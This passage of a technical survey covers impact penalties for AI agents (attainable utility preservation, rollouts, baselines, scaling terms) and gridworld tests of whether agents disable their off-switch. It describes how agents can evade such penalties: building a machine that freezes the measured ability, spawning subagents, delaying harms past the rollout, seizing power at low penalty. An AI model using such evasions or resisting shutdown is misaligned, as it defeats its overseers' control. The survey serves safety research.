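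Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this is simple to compute but misses every effect that comes after the chosen step. They compare the rollouts at all later steps, using what they call the rollout value:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops starting from $s_t$, and $V_x$ is the value for one state or one auxiliary goal, as in the common form of the two penalties. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so the rollout value is an average over the whole simulated future in which nearer steps count more. The penalty applies the function $f$ to the difference between the rollout values of the baseline and the current state. In a deterministic world the sum follows from a recursion, with $I(s)$ for the state that one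 no-op leads to:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks after $n$ steps. Until then the agent could still take the vase off, so the goal of having an intact vase keeps a value of 1 (ignoring the time needed to remove it). After the vase breaks, the value is 0. The table gives the loss for this goal at $\gamma = 0.996$. Under the recursive version, the loss is $\gamma^n$.

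| Steps until the vase breaks | No rollout | One comparison, at step 9 | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The single comparison also misses an effect that starts and ends before step 9, such as a power cut that ends at step 5. The sum detects the power cut, but it takes the difference between two averages, so if an action makes a goal harder for a while and easier later, the two changes partly cancel.

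### Plans that outlast the rollout

Now suppose the agent has 20 steps to disable the switch, and the penalty compares rollouts at a single point nine steps ahead. In the first ten steps, both rollouts end with the agent switched on, either because it has disabled the switch or because it still has time to. The values are equal, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.

A planner that looks nine steps ahead doesn't benefit from this, because the shutdown lies outside its plans, and once its plans reach the shutdown, the rollout does too. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead has a reason to disable the switch from the start and can do so without any penalty. The recursive sum would give a penalty of about 230 at the first step.

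The cut-off also lets an agent avoid the penalty by choosing a harmful action with a longer delay. If one belt drops a vase after eight steps and another after twelve, an agent that wants the vase out of its way gets a penalty for using the first and none for using the second. Designers can move the cut-off by lengthening the rollout, but they have to do so again whenever the agent's plans get longer. The recursive sum has no cut-off, but its discount shrinks late effects. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks after 500 steps adds less than 0.01 to the sum.

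Naiff and Goel consider a version in which the agent commits to a policy for a window of steps and the penalty compares the result with that of doing nothing for the same window. The agent can then offset, or undo, its own effects inside the window, and the penalty still misses effects that arrive after it. Naiff and Goel think a little offsetting may be welcome, since people want a robot to close the door behind it. Offsetting over long periods worries them more, because other people may have made decisions that rely on the change.

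### The off-switch in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the example in a gridworld called Correction. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can remove the off-switch by touching it, and if it hasn't done so within two steps, the episode ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but it can't get there in time without removing the switch. Removing the switch subtracts 2 from a performance score that the agent never observes, so the best outcome is for the agent to fail at its task.

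The model-free agent learns its 30 auxiliary action values by trial and error and has no simulator for running rollouts, so it can compare an action only with a single no-op. Its action values already assume that it will disable the switch on the next step. It did disable the switch, except when $\lambda$ was above 1, where the penalty for ending the episode outweighs the reward for the goal. Of these experiments, this one came closest to a planner that looks further ahead than its penalty does, because the agent learned from whole episodes about a shutdown that the one-step comparison missed.

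The planning agents' plans and rollouts both ran to step 9, well past the shutdown. Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts were long enough to include the relevant interaction.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same environment under the name Survival Incentive, with agents that learned by trial and error. They could not test their recursive rollouts in it because their implementation assumed a deterministic environment, and this one is not deterministic. They report only the starting-state and inaction baselines.

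| Penalty | Baseline | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, gains and losses | stepwise, with rollouts | left switch alone | not tested |
| AUP, gains and losses | stepwise, no rollouts | disabled it | not tested |
| AUP, losses only | stepwise, with rollouts | disabled it | not tested |
| AUP, gains and losses | inaction | left switch alone | left switch alone |
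| AUP, losses only | inaction | not tested | disabled it |
| RR, gains and losses | inaction | not tested | left switch alone |
| RR, losses only | inaction | disabled it | disabled it |
| AUP, gains and losses | starting state | disabled it | left switch alone |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent in the comparison world has already shut down, so the penalty can detect the difference without a rollout. The losses-only versions of RR and AUP still fail, because staying on is a gain, which they don't penalize. Discounting didn't change this result for RR. Krakovna and colleagues add that the pattern doesn't hold in a related gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Whether a penalty discourages an agent from disabling its off switch can therefore depend on how the designer represents being switched off.

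The starting-state results conflict. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because removing it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to the problem of delayed effects. The DeepMind blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the agreement between the two sets of experiments as encouraging, with this result as the exception.

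### Doing nothing at a bend

Every rollout relies on the no-op being harmless, but in a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues used this case to show that the penalty misses a coffee spill if the car crashes in the baseline. The formulas also imply that counting gains penalizes the steering itself. Suppose the penalty averages over ten auxiliary goals, each with a value of 1 if the car is fit for it and 0 if not, and two of them need clean seats. Doing nothing at a bend wrecks the car, so steering raises all ten values from 0 to 1, and a penalty that counts gains is 1.0 at every bend. If the agent steers but spills coffee, only eight values rise, so the spill lowers the penalty to 0.8. A penalty that counts only losses is 0 in both cases.

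These numbers don't change if the rollout ends before the next bend. But if it continues past the bend, the car crashes in both branches, because the agent steers once and then lets go. The two branches then look alike, so almost nothing the agent does in the car has a penalty.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault in an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but not the landing, so the penalty treats an ordinary jump as a fall. They propose that the rollout after the action should follow another policy, such as the agent's current one, so that the agent can land. But a no-op in the gridworlds stands for being switched off, so a no-op rollout has the advantage of showing what happens if somebody stops the agent halfway through its plan. An agent may also exploit the no-op rollout by building a subagent, another system that goes on acting while the agent stands still.

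Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over a moving car from a human driver, and doing nothing from the start would then also end in a crash. They want the baseline to be a safe policy, perhaps one that experts design, and call this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better default for the car, but said this is hard to define independently of the task. In a comment on a forum post by Krakovna, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline.

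The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. If something bad happens in the default world, the agent did not cause it, so the penalty should not count it. This answers the complaint that inaction can be harmful, but it does not help with the coffee, which the agent spills itself. Krakovna also told AXRP that "doing nothing" is well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world.

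### Delayed effects against offsetting

Even a perfect rollout misses some delayed effects. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), described the general problem in the LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In her example, a car has to drive down a straight road to point B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default.

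The rollout at the start predicts that accelerating and then doing nothing will kill the pedestrian, so accelerating gets a large penalty. The agent accepts it because it can't reach point B otherwise. One step later, running the red light is the default, so continuing has no penalty, while braking would probably get one because it deviates from the default. The agent has already received the penalty for the death, whether or not it kills the pedestrian, so it has no further reason to stop.

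The example of the open front door, which changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline, works the same way. Suppose the broken vase counts for 0.5. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, opening the door has a penalty of 0.5. Leaving it open adds nothing, while shutting it adds another 0.5 if gains count, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that leaves the door open gets a penalty of 0.5 because the vase is intact in the baseline, and an agent that shuts it gets no penalty for the vase.

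Braking and shutting the door both count as offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do either, but it also removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline keeps all of these incentives. Krakovna distinguishes the cases by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase is the point of the task, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop.

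She proposed leaving that distinction to the task reward. If the agent receives a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it off the belt, it no longer gains by putting the vase back, and the designer can use the inaction baseline. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward for finished states that is large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects in those states. Many tasks have no finished state and give rewards along the way. And an agent that goes on collecting rewards after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off, the behavior Correction tests for. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the environment, forbidding the agent to tamper with the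 consequences of the goal state, and letting it offset everything else. They do not yet have a version for tasks without a goal state.

When the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The baseline then includes the rescued vase, but includes the open door only once the agent reaches the shop. The method assumes that rewards are rare and come only for real progress, and it still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end.

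Another of her variants would compute one penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of doing nothing. In the comments she added that one could compare the two after a random number of steps $N$. If $N$ has no upper limit, the comparison can cover a plan of any length, and a plan that includes braking gets credit for it. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

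## Gains in power that the auxiliary goals do not register

In the off-switch example, the only auxiliary reward was for being switched on. In 2020 Alexander Turner considered the same reward for a far more capable agent, one that can instantly work out the best policy for any goal. Staying switched on has little to do with most tasks, but most things that make an agent powerful also make it harder to switch off. Money, spare computers and control of the off-switch all improve its chances of staying on, so a penalty on changes in those chances should discourage the agent from acquiring them, without the designer having to describe anything that people value.

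Suppose a robot has a 1% risk at each step of somebody switching it off permanently, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its attainable utility for survival is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 50$. Today is its only chance to take over a backup power supply, which would cut the risk to 0.1% and raise its attainable utility to about 91. The scaled penalty for taking it over is $41/50 \approx 0.8$ before multiplying by $\lambda$.

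Turner also suggested adding a week-long inaction rollout. He thought this version would penalize the AI in all the classic stories of AI catastrophe, since the AI gains power in each.

### A machine that holds the measurement still

Turner then described how a very capable agent could avoid the penalty. The penalty depends on how long the robot could survive if it devoted itself to survival from now on. The robot never does this, because it is busy with its task. It can therefore build a machine that monitors its behavior and, only if the robot starts to optimize for survival, limits it to the survival chances it had before.

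Once the machine is running, the robot takes over the backup supply. If the robot now tried to survive, the machine would hold its attainable utility at 50, the same as if the robot had done nothing, so the penalty is 0. As long as the robot sticks to its task, the machine does nothing and the robot can use all the electricity. It could take over the building and then the power grid in the same way.

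This trick could also work with goals other than survival. A machine could react to thirty random goals, provided it could tell from the robot's behavior that the robot was pursuing one of them instead of its task. But the robot has to be able to design such a machine and predict how it would affect the robot's measured abilities. The penalty could therefore work when a designer tests it on a weak agent and then fail on a stronger one, even with the same formula.

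### Using the agent's own reward

Turner's remedy was to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward too. He based this on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that the best policies for goals in conflict with human interests tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps with almost any goal. If the conjecture is right, removing an agent's incentive to gain power also removes its incentive to cause a catastrophe.

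An agent that gains power for the sake of its task becomes better able to collect $R$, so Turner penalized that ability directly:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\big|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The monitoring machine is now useless to the robot, because a machine that holds the robot back whenever it pursues $R$ also holds back its actual work.

One could object that the agent maximizes the penalized reward, and that it might find a way to do much better at this while its ability to collect $R$ stays the same. Turner answered with an upper bound. Let $P_k$ be the penalty at step $k$. It is never negative, so under any policy the penalized rewards add up to at most the plain rewards, and the same holds for the best policy:

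$$V_{AUP}(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k (R_k - P_k)\Big] \;\le\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k R_k\Big] = V_R(s)$$

If the penalty keeps $V_R$ low, $V_{AUP}$ has to stay low too.

The proof is correct, but $V_{AUP}$ can still rise a lot while staying below the bound. Suppose $V_R$ is 100 and $V_{AUP}$ is 40 because the agent expects 60 in future penalties. If it finds a way to cancel those penalties without changing $V_R$, $V_{AUP}$ can rise to nearly 100, and the agent incurs no penalty for the change. Turner acknowledged this gap but didn't consider it a major problem. Stuart Armstrong and a commenter called Ofer objected that an agent could cancel later penalties by building a subagent.

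The bound also doesn't help if $V_R$ is already high, as it may be for a capable planner, because $V_R$ includes any power the agent could gain later. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.1 per step whatever it does, and can at any time take over a factory and earn 1 per step from then on, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Taking over now has an action value of 99.1. Waiting has an action value of 98.2, because the robot can still take over at the next step. The scaled penalty is only about 0.01, even though taking over raises the robot's reward per step tenfold. A week-long rollout makes no real difference, since the robot could still take over the factory at the end of the week. Only an opportunity that lapses, like the backup supply, gets a large penalty. Turner proposed a new denominator partly to stop penalties like this one from vanishing.

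### Immediate reward and lost ability

Turner also removed the immediate reward from the penalty, so that it compares only the values of the next states. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each paperclip and can make one per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so that $V_R = 10$. Making a paperclip now has an action value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and doing nothing has an action value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The old penalty is $(10 - 9)/9 \approx 0.11$, although the robot is no better at making paperclips afterwards. The next states both have a value of 10, so the new penalty is 0.

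Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this change is safe only if short-sighted pursuit of $R$ is safe, because the penalty no longer covers anything the agent gains within a single step. If the robot could melt down the neighbors' bicycles in one step, collect a reward of 50 and carry on as before, its penalty would be 0. The more an agent can do in one step, the more harm it can do without a penalty.

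Leaving out the immediate reward creates a new problem with resources that the agent can use only once. Suppose the robot has a single coil of wire, enough for ten paperclips, and can use it all in one step. If it does, $V_R$ is 0 afterwards, compared with 10 if it waits, so a penalty on all changes is $10/9 \approx 1.11$. The robot would be fined for finishing its job. Turner's second change was to penalize only increases:

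$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\big)}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after doing nothing. The denominator is unchanged. The table gives the penalties for four actions, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Buying the machine takes one step, during which the robot makes no paperclips, and the offer lapses if the robot waits.

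| Action | Own reward, first version | Without immediate reward | Without immediate reward, increases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| make one paperclip of many | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| use up the only coil of wire | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| buy a machine that doubles output | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| break a vase that the task doesn't involve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last version penalizes only the gain in power. None of the three versions protects the vase, though protecting it was the original purpose of an impact penalty. The random goals that Turner and colleagues used helped preserve the agent's ability to pursue a corrected reward, while $V_R$ measures only its ability to pursue its current reward.

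A reader of Turner's proposal pointed out that a penalty on increases can also discourage an agent from working toward a delayed reward. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a place where it earns a reward of 1, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each step brings the reward closer and so raises $V_R$ compared with waiting, for a scaled penalty of about 0.12. The discounted penalties for the whole walk total $0.80\lambda$, while the reward is worth 0.35 at the start, so the robot does better by standing still at any $\lambda$ above about 0.43, even though walking would give it no power over anyone. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalties total only $0.04\lambda$ and the robot sets off. Turner said he had some sympathy for the view that the own-reward version isn't quite right in general.

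### Experiments in Correction and SafeLife

Turner reported one test of the own-reward version, in Correction, a gridworld with an off-switch and about 19 states. With the own-reward penalty, both changes and the new denominator, the agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or lower, whereas the earlier model-free agent did so at $\lambda$ up to 1. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to mild behavior in richer environments.

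The larger experiments of that year used a learned auxiliary reward instead. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of game levels that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. There, cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbors they have. The SafeLife agent earns rewards for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones, but nothing for the green patterns, which are easy to destroy. Cells next to the agent can't come to life or die, so it can upset a pattern by walking past. The side effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed on their own.

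A SafeLife task has billions of states, so random reward functions like those in the gridworlds would have been far too hard to learn. Instead, the agent moved at random for its first 100,000 steps, and the researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that here compressed each view of the game into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the action values for it. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task under a penalty without a scaling term, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. A comparison agent learned the task with the standard algorithm PPO and no penalty.

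| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| create gray cells | 28% | higher |
| create gray cells, with more green cells in the level | 63% | lower |
| create gray cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state. In two of the tasks where nothing changes at random, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned no reward.

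A single auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers because adding rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They attributed the single reward's success, as they had in the gridworlds, to an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rising and falling together, but they could not explain why adding more rewards made the results worse.

These results come from small agents. Their networks had three hidden layers, no experiment needed more than 3 GB of graphics memory, and the main comparison tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. With more training levels, side effects tended to increase. Such agents could not have planned a machine that fools the measurement, so the experiments can't show whether a stronger agent would find that loophole. The network that estimated the auxiliary action values stayed fixed while the agent learned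 its task, so the penalty for a given action didn't change as the agent improved, but it relied on an estimate of ability that could become outdated.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) did not test the own-reward version. In the reviews on the paper's NeurIPS page, one reviewer asked whether the task reward would work as the auxiliary reward and called this a very interesting experiment to run. The same reviewer considered the results a significant contribution as a proof of concept that AUP can scale. No later published test of the own-reward version seems to exist, in SafeLife or elsewhere.

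Turner's hopes for impact penalties on very capable systems had faded by 2021. He told AXRP that even if designers could set exactly how much impact an AI may have, competing companies would be tempted to allow a little more, and some would allow too much. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Overman and Bayati's more recent method, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but takes its scores from outside overseers, such as smaller models, instead of the agent's own reward.

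## A scaling term that grows with the agent's power

AUP divides the raw penalty by the agent's own attainable utility after a no-op, so the same change incurs a smaller penalty once the agent has more power. The robot that could take over a factory already had the factory in its attainable utility, so AUP divided the raw penalty by 98.2. The scaled penalty for the takeover was only about 0.01.

### What the division corrects

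The division cancels the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards, so units are not the problem. If a designer makes every auxiliary reward ten times larger, the charging robot's action values of 0.81 and 0.729 become 8.1 and 7.29, but the scaled penalty for a step towards the charger stays at 0.11.

Adding a positive constant to the auxiliary reward, however, shrinks the penalty. Suppose the designer gives the robot an extra auxiliary reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. The best way to reach the charger stays the same, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ every value rises by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The two actions' values still differ by 0.081, and dividing that by 10.729 gives a penalty of 0.0075, about fifteen times smaller than before. The penalty for smashing the charger drops from 1 to 0.07.

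Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proved in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that the penalty stays the same under both kinds of change if the denominator is a difference between action values. The denominator they usually use is not such a difference. When a reader pointed this out, Turner agreed and suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead.

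An agent can cause the same shift without anyone editing a reward function. If it secures a steady source of value that it keeps whether it acts or waits, both action values rise together and every later penalty shrinks.

### The same damage at a lower price

Suppose breaking a vase lowers a robot's attainable utility by 5. The penalty is $0.5\lambda$ for a robot with an attainable utility of 10 and $0.05\lambda$ for one with an attainable utility of 100. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalties are 0.34 and 0.03. If going around the vase reduces reward by 0.1, the weaker robot goes around it and the stronger robot breaks it.

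Abilities that have nothing to do with the vase can also shrink the penalty, because the scaling term adds up the values of all the auxiliary goals. If a robot has two goals, each worth 10, the penalty for ruining the first is $10\lambda/20 = 0.5\lambda$. If the robot then becomes much better at the second goal, so that it is worth 90, the penalty for ruining the first falls to $10\lambda/100 = 0.1\lambda$. Turner later described the method as scaling each goal separately and averaging the results, which keeps the penalty at $0.5\lambda$ in both cases. This doesn't help when the robot also becomes better at the first goal.

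Gains in power have a further problem, which is that values have a ceiling. If no reward exceeds 1 per step, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. Turner's example puts attainable utility on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most any agent could get:

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{0.5}\lambda = 0.8\lambda \qquad\qquad \frac{0.99 - 0.9}{0.9}\lambda = 0.1\lambda$$

He thought an agent could get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people, since the agent would already have made the easy gains. The penalty for the second step is an eighth as large as the penalty for the first.

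For the survival goal from the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent has half the maximum value if its risk of being switched off is about 1 in 99 at each step. To reach 0.9 of the maximum, it has to cut that risk to about 1 in 890, and to reach 0.99, to about 1 in 9,800. Each reduction makes the agent roughly ten times harder to switch off, but the second incurs a far smaller penalty.

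An agent that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, so the penalty for any gain is at most $0.11\lambda$. For an agent at 0.99, the limit is $0.01\lambda$. Turner added that a very capable agent may stay near the ceiling almost regardless of what happens to it. Most people who have thought about confining a superintelligent AI to a sealed computer expect it to escape, and if they are right, confining it barely lowers the value of its best plan. He asked whether anything short of shutdown would ever change the agent's measured power much.

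When the agent is weak, the division errs the other way and makes the penalty too large. An agent that goes from 0.01 to 0.41 faces a penalty of $40\lambda$, compared with $0.8\lambda$ for the same gain of 0.4 starting from 0.5. If doing nothing leads straight to shutdown, the denominator is 0, and Turner and colleagues leave out the division.

### Dividing by the impact of a small action

The mild action that Turner suggested to his reader goes back to his 2018 proposal, posted on LessWrong as TurnTrout, to measure every penalty in units of the penalty for a small reference action. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. At every step the agent estimates the penalty for sending the signal, and this estimate becomes the "impact unit". The agent is then allowed a total penalty of $N$ units.

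An agent could enlarge its budget by making the paperclip device more disruptive, so the proposal adds a fixed penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. Utilities in this version lie between 0 and 1, so this penalty makes any such action worse than doing nothing. As a further precaution, the agent can take the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions and keep the lowest figure it has ever computed.

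This handles the ceiling if the unit also shrinks as the agent gains power. Suppose making one paperclip changes attainable utility by 0.001 for an agent at 0.5, but by only 0.0001 for an agent at 0.9, which has more resources to spare. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 then carries a penalty of 400 units, and moving from 0.9 to 0.99 carries a penalty of 900. Turner expected an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware to keep roughly the same impact budget as before, though it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently.

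But the unit and the other impacts don't have to shrink at the same rate. If the agent learns a nearly effortless way to make paperclips, the unit might fall to a tenth of its size while the impact of digging a ditch stays the same, so the ditch's penalty would become ten times as large. Keeping the lowest unit ever recorded makes such a change permanent, even if it came from one bad estimate. Turner considered an agent with perfect control over every particle. It can undo anything, so no action affects its abilities and the unit is 0. His rule then adds a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the no-op, and the agent does nothing. He called this result trivial and not representative of how the agent would usually behave.

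Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the agent would be useful even in ordinary cases. People might understand and accept the reference action, but any other action might make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. The agent could then make only its one paperclip. Shah pointed out that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all the criteria Turner had listed for a good impact measure.

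Turner and colleagues kept the unit in one version of their 2019 paper, but defined it as a hundredth of the summed values after a no-op, with a default budget of $N = 150$. This is equivalent to the ordinary scaling term with $\lambda = 0.67$, since $1/(150 \times 0.01) \approx 0.67$. They recommended using a real reference action wherever a low-impact one is generally available, and gave an example. A vacuum robot in a one-square world earns $0.5^k$ for sucking up dirt for the $k$-th time. It can also dump the dirt back out, so it maximizes its reward by sucking and dumping forever. The reference action, "stall", forces the robot to do nothing on the following step as well.

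With the robot's own reward as the only auxiliary goal, and $Q$ for the value of sucking up the dirt now, waiting is worth $\gamma Q$ and stalling $\gamma^2 Q$. The penalty for sucking is $(1-\gamma)Q$ and the penalty for stalling is $\gamma(1-\gamma)Q$. Dividing the first by $N$ times the second gives

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,Q}{N\gamma(1-\gamma)\,Q} = \frac{1}{N\gamma}.$$

$Q$ has dropped out, so the penalty no longer depends on how much the robot could achieve. The robot sucks up dirt only while $0.5^k$ is greater than $1/(N\gamma)$. With $N = 150$ and $\gamma = 0.996$, it does so at most seven times, and doubling $N$ allows one more. Dumping the dirt is also penalized, so the real number is lower. The limit is less clear-cut in a world where dirt builds up by itself, because the robot can then often do better by waiting.

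### Dividing by what the agent loses by waiting

Turner's 2020 replacement doesn't need a paperclip device. It divides by the gap between the optimal value and the value of doing nothing for one step, which he called the disadvantage of inaction. Together with the changes from the previous section (the agent's own reward as the only goal, no immediate reward in the numerator, and a penalty only for increases), this gives

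$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The new denominator is the raw penalty that the agent's best action would get under the original formula. It is a difference between action values, so adding a constant to the reward no longer changes the result. If the best action is the step from 0.5 to 0.9 and waiting would leave the agent at 0.5, the denominator is 0.4 (ignoring discounting and immediate reward).

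| Best available step | Gain | Penalty, old denominator | Gap | Penalty, new denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | $0.8\lambda$ | 0.4 | $\lambda$ |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | $0.1\lambda$ | 0.09 | $\lambda$ |
| 0.9 to 0.901 | 0.001 | $0.001\lambda$ | 0.001 | $\lambda$ |

Turner noted that the penalty generally stays at or below $\lambda$. The reason is that the optimal value $V_R(s)$ is at least as high as the value of any particular action $a$:

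$$V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing) \;\ge\; \big[r(s,a) - r(s,\varnothing)\big] + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)]\big)$$

If the action earns at least as much immediate reward as the no-op, the denominator is at least $\gamma$ times the numerator, and the penalty is at most $\lambda/\gamma$, or $1.004\lambda$ at $\gamma = 0.996$. An action that gives up reward now for more ability later can receive a larger penalty. For example, if a robot's best action gives up 1 unit of reward now and adds 2 to its later value, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the denominator is only $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, and the penalty is $(2/0.8)\lambda = 2.5\lambda$.

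For the factory, the numerator is $100 - 99.1 = 0.9$ and the gap is $99.1 - 98.2 \approx 0.89$. The penalty for taking over rises from about $0.01\lambda$ to $1.01\lambda$, and the option of taking over tomorrow no longer keeps it small. But the robot incurs this penalty only once, and the factory raises its total reward from 10 to 99, so the robot would still take over at any $\lambda$ below about 88.

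As the last row of the table shows, the change also means that a trivial gain is penalized as much as a large one if it is the best thing the agent can do. The formula penalizes the share of the available gain that the agent takes, so the penalty for an action depends on the agent's other options. Suppose a robot at 0.5 can take an action that raises it to 0.6, but only if it acts now. The penalty is $\lambda$. If the robot then discovers another fleeting chance that would raise it to 0.99, the available gain grows from 0.1 to 0.49, and the penalty for the first action falls to about $0.2\lambda$. A robot that sees a way to seize a great deal of power is therefore penalized less for moderate gains, even if it never uses that way.

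When the gap is exactly 0, doing nothing is the best the agent can do, so Turner has it do nothing. When the gap is just above 0 and the agent has to learn its values, small estimation errors can change the penalty a lot. If the true gain and gap are both 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the estimated gain can make the penalty anything from 0 to $2\lambda$. With a gap of 0.4, the same error changes the penalty by only 0.25% of $\lambda$.

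### The rescaled penalty in Correction

When Turner tested the new formula in Correction, the off-switch gridworld, the highest $\lambda$ at which the agent disables the switch fell from 1 to 0.125. The old limit had little to do with the switch, because the original model-free agent's only substantial penalty was for ending the level.

The rescaled agent receives no penalty for finishing, since the lost value is a decrease. It is instead penalized by about $\lambda$ for each step of the best plan on the way to the goal, and these penalties add up. A much wider range of penalty weights keeps the agent from touching the switch.

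The step penalties would add up in the same way without a switch. For the robot ten steps from a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalties for the walk totaled $0.04\lambda$ under the old denominator. Under the new one, the penalty is $1.004\lambda$ per step and the total is about $9.9\lambda$, so the robot stays where it is at any $\lambda$ above roughly 0.1. A penalty weight high enough to protect the switch in Correction would also keep the robot from taking this harmless walk.

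Shah gave a general argument that, in a deterministic world where rewards depend only on the state, the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ at every step of the optimal plan as long as acting beats waiting. He concluded that the penalties add up to infinity, but his sum leaves out discounting. With discounting, the total for an endless optimal plan is $\lambda/(\gamma(1-\gamma))$, or about $251\lambda$ at $\gamma = 0.996$. His main point still holds, because the penalty is the same whether or not the plan gains any power over anyone. He thought the formula made the agent settle for a mediocre plan rather than limiting its impact. In his calculation, a fixed denominator didn't solve the problem. If the world stands still whenever the agent does, the formula amounts to penalizing each state in proportion to how good that state is for the agent's goal.

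The Correction gridworld can't settle this, since the best outcome there is for the agent to fail at its task, and an agent that never moves gets the top score. Krakovna suggested a gridworld with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, does so and also takes over the world, or does nothing. She wanted the agent to choose the first, but suspected that it would jump between the other two as $\lambda$ changed. Turner later said he was not satisfied with the formula, because it penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective, and that averaging over several goals probably gives more sensible incentives. By then, Turner and colleagues had dropped the scaling term from their SafeLife penalty and divided only by the number of auxiliary rewards.

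### Which action counts as doing nothing

The 2020 formula uses the no-op in both the numerator and the denominator, so the choice of no-op could affect both. Turner thought this choice hardly mattered. He expected that even a randomly selected action would work, and that problems would arise only if the baseline action systematically helped the agent gain ability.

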